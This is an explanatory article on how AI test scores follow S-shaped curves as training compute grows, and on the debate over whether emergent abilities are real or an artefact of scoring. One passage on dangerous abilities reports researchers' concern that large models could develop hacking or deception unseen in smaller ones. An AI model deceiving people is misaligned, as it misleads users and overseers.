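# S-shaped capability curves and threshold effects in forecasting AI abilities from compute

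## Compute, loss, test scores and the S-shaped curve

An S-shaped capability curve shows how an AI model's score on some test changes with the computing power used to train it. Models trained with little computing power score near zero, or near what guessing would earn. Scores then climb steeply over some range and level off near the top of the scale. Most of the research concerns large language models, which learn to predict text and are then used for other tasks, such as answering exam questions or writing code.

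The S-shaped curve can make it hard to forecast what the next model will be able to do. Training a large model costs so much that developers usually do it only once, so they have to forecast its abilities from smaller models. If the smaller models all score on the flat left part of the S, their scores look much the same whether the steep part is near or far. Researchers also disagree about whether the steep part is a sudden change in the model or a gradual change that the scoring makes look sudden.

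### Training compute and loss

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training runs text through the calculation in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole process. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the usual estimate is

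C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from a count by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again.

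For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model, has less than half as many parameters (70 billion) but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its compute comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's. The rule is approximate. For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from the same laboratory, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report 5.76 × 10²³ in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. An error of that size is barely visible on plots where compute varies by many factors of ten.

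Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69, one at 0.1 adds 2.30, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Some writers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information.

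Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor multiplies loss by a fixed factor. The exponent was about 0.050 when the developer split compute well between parameters and data. At that rate, ten times the compute leaves 89% of the loss, and doubling it leaves about 97%. These reductions are small, but the relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no kink.

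Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and refined the law to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having a finite amount of training text. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had favoured putting most of any extra compute into parameters. Only the part of the loss above E can shrink, and it also shrinks slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving that part takes roughly 90 times the compute.

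The law has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind it were ambiguous by as much as 15%. They refitted the law using three interpretations of those counts and each time got much the same constants and the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The law is less reliable for extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. Loss therefore falls smoothly as compute increases, and the law can predict it over short extrapolations but not exactly over long ones.

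The law also describes training with the same kind of data and the same method throughout, but in practice both improve. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models, measured on its own code (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster per year than before. Because the losses are plotted against date, nobody outside OpenAI can tell from them how much of the change came from more compute, so Raschka asks for the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, points out another limit of loss. It describes a model after the first stage of training, on text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn,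 among other things, to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

### Scoring a test

Most people care about downstream tasks, such as arithmetic, exam questions or programming, rather than next-token prediction for its own sake. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for marking the answers.

Scoring rules vary between benchmarks. Under exact match, an answer earns credit only if all of it matches the answer key, so a long sum with one wrong digit scores the same as a completely wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator usually counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. For code, the evaluator runs the model's program and checks whether it passes a set of tests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties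 of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used all three rules across twelve benchmarks, with exact match for school mathematics and trivia, for example, and pass rates for two sets of programming problems.

Random guessing earns almost nothing under exact match, but on four-option questions it earns 25%. This is the chance level, and the curve starts there. Krajewski and colleagues did not take it for granted. They trained ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and used their average score as the floor. To compare benchmarks with different floors they then rescaled the scores:

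adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that answers 25% of four-option questions correctly gets an adjusted score of 0, and one that answers 62.5% correctly gets 0.5. The top of the scale may also need a correction. Benchmarks contain questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, so even a faultless model can score somewhat below 100%.

Their own measurements, on models of up to 17 billion parameters, show the S-shape clearly. On ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage), the accuracy curve steepens at low compute and flattens at high compute.

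### The logistic function

The commonest formula for such a curve is the logistic function. Write M for the amount of compute at the midpoint and k for the slope. Then

p = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^k)

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × p

The floor is the chance level, the ceiling is the score at which the curve flattens, and M is the compute at which the score is halfway between them. A larger k makes the curve steeper. Textbooks more often write the first line in the equivalent form 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where x and m are the natural logarithms of C and M.

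The formula is easier to handle through the odds, p/(1 − p), because these are simply (C/M)^k. With k = 1, ten times the compute means ten times the odds. A model at a tenth of the midpoint compute has odds of 1 to 10, or 9%; at the midpoint it has even odds; at ten times the midpoint it has odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds = k × (log C − log M)

which is a straight line. The S disappears. On the log-odds scale the model improves by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, all the way along, and the flat ends and the steep middle come from translating log-odds back into percentages. Going from 1% to 9% takes about as much as going from 9% to 50%, though on an ordinary plot the first looks like almost nothing and the second like a breakthrough.

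The horizontal axis on these plots is also logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by a fixed factor. This scale is useful because loss follows a power law, which means its logarithm changes linearly with the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues show how this relationship can produce a smooth S-shaped curve in log compute when an answer consists of many tokens. But the logarithmic axis makes it easy to misjudge how sudden a rise is. A short step on the plot may be a tenfold increase in training compute, for example from training a model with about three times the parameters on about three times the text. Developers often release only a few sizes of a model, so the whole rise can fall between two neighbouring points and look like a sudden jump when a line joins them.

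### Why the curve is an S

The S-shape follows partly from the scoring scale. Scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so if very weak models score near the floor and very strong ones near the ceiling, the curve must be flat at both ends and rise in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0% on a hard test, and good and extremely good models both score 100% on an easy one, so a test separates models only while they are within its range. This argument applies to a test of anything, but it does not establish how wide the steep part is, which forecasters need to know.

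The width of the curve depends largely on the benchmark's questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark score as a model's success rate at each level of difficulty, averaged over the levels at which the benchmark has questions. The curve is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, interpret the slope of their fitted curves the same way.

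A made-up example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose each question has a compute threshold, and models below it always fail the question while models above it always solve it. Suppose also that these thresholds, measured in powers of ten, follow a normal distribution. A model's score is then the share of questions whose thresholds are below its compute. The table gives this score for two benchmarks, whose thresholds have standard deviations of 1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude, and then the scores on the same questions when models can guess from four options.

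| Compute relative to the middle | Spread 1.0 | Spread 0.3 | Spread 1.0, four options | Spread 0.3, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one hundredth | 2% | 0% | 27% | 25% |
| one tenth | 16% | 0.04% | 37% | 25% |
| about one third | 31% | 5% | 48% | 29% |
| at the middle | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| about three times | 69% | 95% | 77% | 96% |
| ten times | 84% | 99.96% | 88% | 99.97% |
| a hundred times | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

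With the wide spread, the score goes from 16% to 84% as compute grows a hundredfold, which most people would call steady progress. With the narrow spread, it goes from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over the same range. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 370 times the compute with the wide spread and about 6 times with the narrow one. The models learn the same way in both cases, one question at a time, and only the mix of questions differs.

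For the columns with four options, a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, so its score is 0.25 + 0.75s. Guessing raises the left end of the curve to 25% and compresses the whole rise into 75 points. It also makes early progress hard to detect, because a model that can solve 5% of the questions scores about 29% instead of 25%, a difference that luck can easily produce on a test of a hundred questions.

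The example uses a normal curve and most of the literature uses a logistic one, but the choice makes little practical difference. A logistic curve with k = 0.74 stays within one percentage point of the normal curve with spread 1.0, and k = 2.5 does nearly the same for spread 0.3. The two usually fit real data about equally well. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, tracked AI agents on 134 long tasks and fitted several S-shaped formulas to their average score. On a 100-point scale, the fitting error was 0.390 points for the logistic curve, 0.398 for the normal curve and 0.717 for a straight line in log time.

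*EdgeBench* plots agents' scores against hours of work, so it provides no evidence about training compute, but it illustrates the effect of averaging well. On single tasks, scores stayed flat for long periods, rose abruptly, or fell. The average over all 134 tasks followed a smooth S-curve, and averaging over more tasks steadily improved the fit.

A smooth average curve can come from gradual progress on each question as well as from many small jumps. In the example each question flips from failure to success at a single point, but real questions need not do that. The standard tool here is item response theory, a method from educational testing that Sun and colleagues use to measure difficulty. In its simplest version, the chance of solving a question is a logistic function of the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, with a guessing term added for multiple choice, so each question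 has its own S-shaped curve. Suppose instead that these are cumulative normal curves of width w, and that the questions' difficulties are normally distributed with spread d. The average is then also a cumulative normal curve, with width √(w² + d²). A width of 1.0 can therefore come from questions of very different difficulty that are each learned suddenly (w = 0, d = 1) or from equally hard questions that are each learned gradually (w = 1, d = 0). Distinguishing these cases requires results on single questions, because the average scores are the same, and much of the dispute about sudden abilities depends on such results.

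Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 real benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. Many benchmarks also had gaps, or ranges of difficulty with few or no questions. A model that improves only within a gap may show no gain, even if the test is repeated many times. Where questions are bunched together, scores rise sharply instead. A benchmark with half its questions tightly packed around 10²² FLOP and the other half around 10²⁴ would give a curve with two jumps and a plateau at 50%, and a forecaster who saw only the plateau might mistake it for the ceiling. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that benchmarks differ in how their questions are spread. The questions in some are nearly alike in difficulty, while those in ARC-Challenge, a harder set of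 science questions, vary much more. Neither study measures difficulty in units of compute, so their figures cannot directly replace the 1.0 and 0.3 in the example.

### Forecasting from the flat end

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²² FLOP and it answers 2 of 200 questions correctly on an exact-match test. If the curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100%, the midpoint is near 10²⁴ FLOP (100 times the model's compute) when k = 1, but near 10²³ FLOP (10 times) when k = 2. The model could also easily have got 0 or 4 questions right by chance, which would change both estimates.

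A second, smaller model would help determine the slope, but its score would be hard to measure. With k = 1, a model with 10²¹ FLOP should get about 0.1%, which on 200 questions will usually look like zero. Even perfect measurements at those two points would not determine the ceiling. A curve that tops out at 100% and another that tops out at 50% can agree at 10²² FLOP and differ by about a thousandth of a percentage point at 10²¹, yet reach 91% and 48% at 10²⁵. On a four-option test, the developer could not detect even a 1% success rate, because it would raise the expected score only from 25% to 25.75%, while chance alone moves a score on 200 questions by about three points.

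Ho and colleagues encountered the problem with real data. They suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are too high because most models still score near the bottom on them.

Even when developers know a model's loss in advance, they still have to work out which abilities come with that loss. The question matters in practice because Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a common measure for safety standards. When the company's figures came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). His remark is not a survey of forecasts, and some researchers have published forecasts of particular test scores that came out close. Researchers disagree about how widely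 such forecasts can succeed. Some hold that certain abilities are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly at a certain scale, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have revealed them. Others hold that models improve gradually and that the jumps come from the scoring, especially from rules that give no credit for a partly right answer. A third group holds that, whatever causes the S-shape, test scores follow curves regular enough to fit on small models and extend to larger ones.

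## The view that abilities appear abruptly at a certain scale

The researchers who argued in 2021 and 2022 that abilities appear abruptly took the idea from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson agreed with other physicists that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large systems behave. Many particles together have "entirely new properties" that nobody would find by extrapolating from a few. His most striking example was superconductivity, in which a material conducts electricity without resistance. Physicists took 30 years to explain it, even though they already knew all the laws they needed.

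In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the word "emergent" to the writer G. H. Lewes in 1877, and its use for neural networks to the physicist John Hopfield in 1982.

### From physics to language models

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) applied Anderson's idea to current AI. He defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour caused by a quantitative change, as when rising temperature melts ice. One example was GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared within a 30-fold increase in model size.

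A few months later, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt reserved the term "phase transition" for qualitative changes that are also sharp, and listed four cases. Cheap storage had made it practical to learn from large datasets, and faster hardware had made it practical to train deep neural networks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Small networks that had only memorised the answers to their training puzzles after 1,000 steps began to solve unseen puzzles after about 100,000. Steinhardt concluded that extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because trends have repeatedly broken in the past, and extrapolating that pattern suggests that current trends will break too.

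That was thin evidence. In an appendix, *More Is Different in Other Domains*, Steinhardt called extrapolating from four data points "pretty sketchy" and relied instead on how common emergence is in other sciences, especially biology. The storage and hardware cases also concern which methods were practical for researchers, and those changes took years, so they are weak evidence that a single ability can appear abruptly.

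Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, accept that loss falls smoothly but argue that performance on a single task can change quickly. Each task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so the average over all text hardly moves, much as a single day's weather is harder to predict than the average for a season. In the test scores they report, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The score of a Google model that writes programs rose from 6% to 13% when its size doubled, after barely improving over the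 previous hundredfold increase.

The addition scores do not rule out a smooth curve. A logistic curve through GPT-3's two larger scores has a slope k of about 1.5 and gives just under 1% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit two points, so this does not prove that the curve is right. Still, a forecaster who had only the small models would have seen only scores below 1%.

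### Measuring a breakthrough

The contributors to BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, tried in 2022 to put a number on abruptness. They ordered the models by size and computed two measures, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reuse in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*:

breakthroughness = R / √(median of d²)

linearity = R / √(mean of d²)

Each d is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. R is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. One huge step greatly raises the mean of the squares but barely changes the median, so a curve that is flat except for a single jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

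Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. R, the difference between the highest and lowest scores, is 85, and the steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70. Breakthroughness is R divided by the median step of 10, which gives 8.5, while linearity is only 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both measures would be 3.

The result depends heavily on which models the evaluator includes. Adding four still weaker models to the example, with scores of 3%, 3.5%, 4% and 4.5%, lowers the median step to 0.5. Breakthroughness then rises from 8.5 to 174, although the jump from 20% to 90% is unchanged.

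One of the contributors writes in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) that they found scores improved gradually on tasks that mostly need knowledge or memory, and suddenly on tasks that involve several steps or have brittle scoring rules.

### The definition and the cases

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered the scattered cases and gave the definition that most later research uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They apply this mainly to few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and gets no further training. In that setting, scores on an emergent ability stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

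An ability that is absent from small models and present in larger ones did not necessarily appear abruptly or unpredictably. It can build up slowly, and even a steep rise would be predictable if something other than the score indicated it in advance. The term "emergence" is also used more loosely here than in complexity science. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) ask for evidence that the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description now explains its behaviour, and a steep test curve cannot provide that. The definition became popular anyway. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper that proposed it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it while noting that others dispute the suddenness.

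The table lists the main cases and gives, for each, the compute of the first model to score above chance and of the next smaller model in the same family.

| Test | First model above chance | Compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model | Compute (FLOP) | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2 |
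| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 14 |
| MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 7 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | about 40 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 7 billion | 8.5 × 10²¹ | about 60 |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9 |

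MMLU looks like the strongest case for abrupt emergence, because three separate model families began to beat random guessing at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and none of their models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did so. But there was no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so Gopher's scores could have risen gradually over a fortyfold range of compute.

Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked solutions and the model then writes out its own intermediate steps. On mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Extra training on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, but helped at about 10²³ FLOP. Training models to write out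 their working for eight-digit addition had a lower threshold, helping from 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a model of only 40 million parameters.

### Word in Context

In the Word in Context test, a model reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word means the same thing in both. GPT-3 scored 49.4% even with 32 examples in the prompt, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried several wordings of the question, but none worked.

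Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that compare two pieces of text, and they suspected that its architecture was the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes about the first sentence can draw on the second. They suggested building a model as large as GPT-3 that is bidirectional, meaning that it uses the context on both sides. This idea had some support, because BERT-Large, a far smaller bidirectional model, scored 69.6% after training on the task itself.

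Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, also stayed at chance. Google then trained PaLM, which processes text from left to right as GPT-3 does, and the largest version scored above chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The jump came between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Both had trained on 780 billion tokens, so more training text cannot explain it. Greater scale was enough, although Brown and colleagues had thought a different design might be needed.

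This precedent is awkward for forecasters. The curve was flat up to GPT-3, and capable researchers naturally concluded that something other than scale was missing. BERT-Large's score does show that the task itself never required 10²⁴ FLOP, but PaLM needed that much to do it from a prompt, without training on the task.

### Why there might be a threshold

Wei and colleagues admit that there are few compelling explanations for why abilities appear abruptly. They suggest that because a language model processes text through one layer after another, a problem that takes l sequential steps of reasoning may need a number of layers that grows at least in proportion to l. For factual questions, they suggest that the model needs enough parameters to hold the relevant knowledge in compressed form. The need for layers could produce a real cut-off, since a model with too few might be unable to finish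 the calculation at all. The need for parameters is a less convincing reason for a jump, because a model with room for half the facts ought to get about half the questions right.

The researchers also looked for a type of task that tends to be emergent and did not find one. Of 210 BIG-Bench tasks, they classed 67 as emergent, 58 as rising smoothly and 45 as flat, with no model above chance; the other 40 fitted none of these groups. Analogical reasoning and telling word senses apart had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, which is odd if multi-step reasoning creates thresholds. Two of the researchers sorted the tasks by hand, partly by judgement. They classed a task about the periodic table as smooth, although the BIG-Bench contributors had singled it out for its high breakthroughness.

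"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" treats the threshold for an ability as something that can change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both had more than twice as many parameters and used more training compute. Better data or changes in the architecture may explain the difference. Instruction training at first helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but it soon worked on one with 11 billion. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP therefore applies only to a particular way of training models at a particular time.

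"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" notes that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. The paper argues that this is probably not the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks and on three tasks scored with partial credit. It also reports LaMDA's loss on the correct answers to six emergent tasks. Scores stayed near chance up to about 10²² FLOP, but the loss was already improving on all six tasks.

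So the small models were getting better at something. On the three tasks where the model writes its answer, the loss curve also bent where the scores began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together at first and separated only later, as accuracy rose. One of these tasks had just 32 questions, so its curve is noisy. Wei and colleagues concluded that the loss shows progress hidden by the scores but gives no straightforward way to predict where the scores will rise. Later work, such as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), looks for the threshold in loss instead of compute.

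### Surprises in larger models

If this view is right, developers cannot predict what a larger model will do by testing smaller ones. Wei and colleagues call the tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", and their list of 45 tasks with flat performance includes sudoku, finding a checkmate in one move, and writing programs. Models have since learned to do at least the last of these. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 93.7% on code generation, though a single score doesn't show whether the ability appeared suddenly.

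The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may appear in large models without existing in smaller ones, so a safety test on a small model proves little about a larger one. Steinhardt worried about hacking and deception, and also about the pace of change, because new abilities had taken between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, describes the results of past attempts to predict abilities before scaling up as "decidedly mixed".

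An ability can also surprise people because nobody thought to test for it. For example, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, an algorithm built for this task. Accuracy rose with model size, but no developer had set out to create this ability.

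Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that scaling laws predict perplexity, but users care about what a model can do, which no law governs. Larger models have gained new abilities so far, but without such a law, past gains do not guarantee later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that models mostly learn tasks contained in their training text. If so, more text stops helping once it adds no new tasks. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that some abilities may never emerge.

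The argument undermines confidence in either direction, since the lack of a law is no reason to expect the gains to stop. The gains did continue, and Berti and colleagues cite o3, an OpenAI model that scored 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions. But o3 also relies on reinforcement learning and on extra computation while answering, so its score is poor evidence about scale alone, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about. Narayanan and Kapoor add that emergent abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure that rises smoothly where the usual score jumps, though they expect such measures to be hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

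## The view that the jumps come from the scoring

Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that for several of the best-known jumps, a measure that rises smoothly is easy to find. They kept the models' answers fixed, changed only the scoring, and found that the jumps disappeared. They concluded that a researcher can create or remove an emergent ability by choosing the scoring rule. Schaeffer got the idea during a lecture, after noticing that many of the claimed abilities appeared only under very specific ways of scoring, according to *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. NeurIPS (2023), one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave the paper an award.

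Schaeffer and colleagues call an ability emergent only if scores change both sharply and unpredictably as models grow. They think steady improvement can look sharp and unpredictable mainly because the scoring rule distorts it. A test may also have too few questions to register rare successes, and there may be too few large models to show the rise in detail.

### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose a model has to write an answer of T tokens, such as the digits of a sum. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the average loss on the right tokens falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

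loss = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' law for ordinary text also has a constant E, for the loss that no model can avoid, but a sum has only one right answer, so a perfect model would have no loss on it. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is

p = e^(−loss)

Exact match gives credit only if all T tokens are right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

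chance of a right answer ≈ p^T = e^(−T × loss)

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving out additions and deletions, its expected value is

edit distance ≈ T × (1 − p)

Doubling the length of an answer doubles its edit distance but squares its chance of an exact match, which makes a small chance much smaller.

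| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

For a 20-token answer, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the average number of wrong tokens from 10 to 6, but the exact-match score stays at practically zero. Raising the chance from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the average number of wrong tokens by less than two, but the exact-match score rises by about 70 percentage points.

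Miranda says in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that the formula produces sharp rises even for a single token and that longer answers should make them worse. On a logarithmic axis, though, longer answers make the formula's rise come later without making it steeper. Going from 5 tokens to 20 multiplies the total loss on the answer by four, and making the model larger by a fixed factor cancels this out, so the curve for 20 tokens is the curve for 5 tokens moved to the right. Short answers can look smoother on published plots partly because even the smallest model is already some way up the curve.

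The steepness depends on a, which describes how fast the loss on the task falls. We can estimate a from GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which rose from 8% for the model with 13 billion parameters to 80% for the one with 175 billion. According to the formula, the total loss on an answer fell from 2.5 to 0.22 between those models. A power law through those two values has an exponent of 0.93 and predicts a score of 0.9% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Krakauer and colleagues report a score of 1% for a model of about that size. A logistic curve through the same two scores would predict about 3%. The formula's prediction is closer, although one extra model is not much of a test.

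The argument also has a gap. Between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models, the loss on additions fell to about one eleventh. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, the same increase in compute lowers the loss on ordinary text by only about 12%. The slow decline of overall loss therefore can't explain the jump by itself. The models must have improved at addition much faster than at text in general, and the formula doesn't explain why. Stanford's lecture slides *Emergent abilities* (2026) include a similar objection, that the argument needs an underlying scaling law and it is unclear whether many of the abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probabilities of single tokens.

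### Multiple-choice questions

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps that Wei and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests to discontinuous scoring. Exact match cannot explain these jumps, because the model only has to choose an option.

On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 scores 0, and a model that gives it 0.51 scores 1. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, changes gradually instead. For each question, it is

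Brier score = sum over the options of (y − p)²

where p is the probability the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The evaluator then averages over all questions, and lower is better. In the example, the Brier score improves only from 0.52 to 0.48. With more than two options, the ordinary score also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong ones. A model that gives the right option 0.4 scores 1 if the other three have 0.2 each, but 0 if one of them has 0.5.

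However, the whole benchmark score jumps only if models start answering many of the questions correctly at about the same model size, and discontinuous scoring doesn't explain why they would.

### Too few questions

Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest success rate it can register. A test with 100 questions has a resolution of 1%, since a model cannot get half a question right. They compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After one toss the only possible estimates are 0 and 1, and a second toss makes 0.5 possible.

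A model with a true success rate of 0.3% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about three times in four (0.997^100 = 0.74). When it does, it looks the same on a plot as a model that cannot do the task at all. With 1,000 questions, the chance of scoring zero falls to 5%.

When answers are long, detecting even one exact match can take an impractical number of questions. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.7 needs about 3,750 questions with 20-token answers to have a 95% chance of at least one exact match. At 0.5 per token, it needs about three million. But 100 such questions contain 2,000 tokens, which is plenty for measuring the error rate per token. Exact match therefore turns a moderate error rate into a very small success rate, which a small test then measures as zero.

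### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument's predictions on the GPT-3 family, including the InstructGPT versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size, and errors rose roughly in proportion to answer length.

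They then went back to exact match and generated more questions. Every model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. So the smaller models had some ability to do these sums, and the original test was too small to detect it. Chance is close to zero here, though, so a model can score above chance and still be useless for these sums. The paper also doesn't give the number of questions in the larger test, so readers can't work out how small a success rate it could detect.

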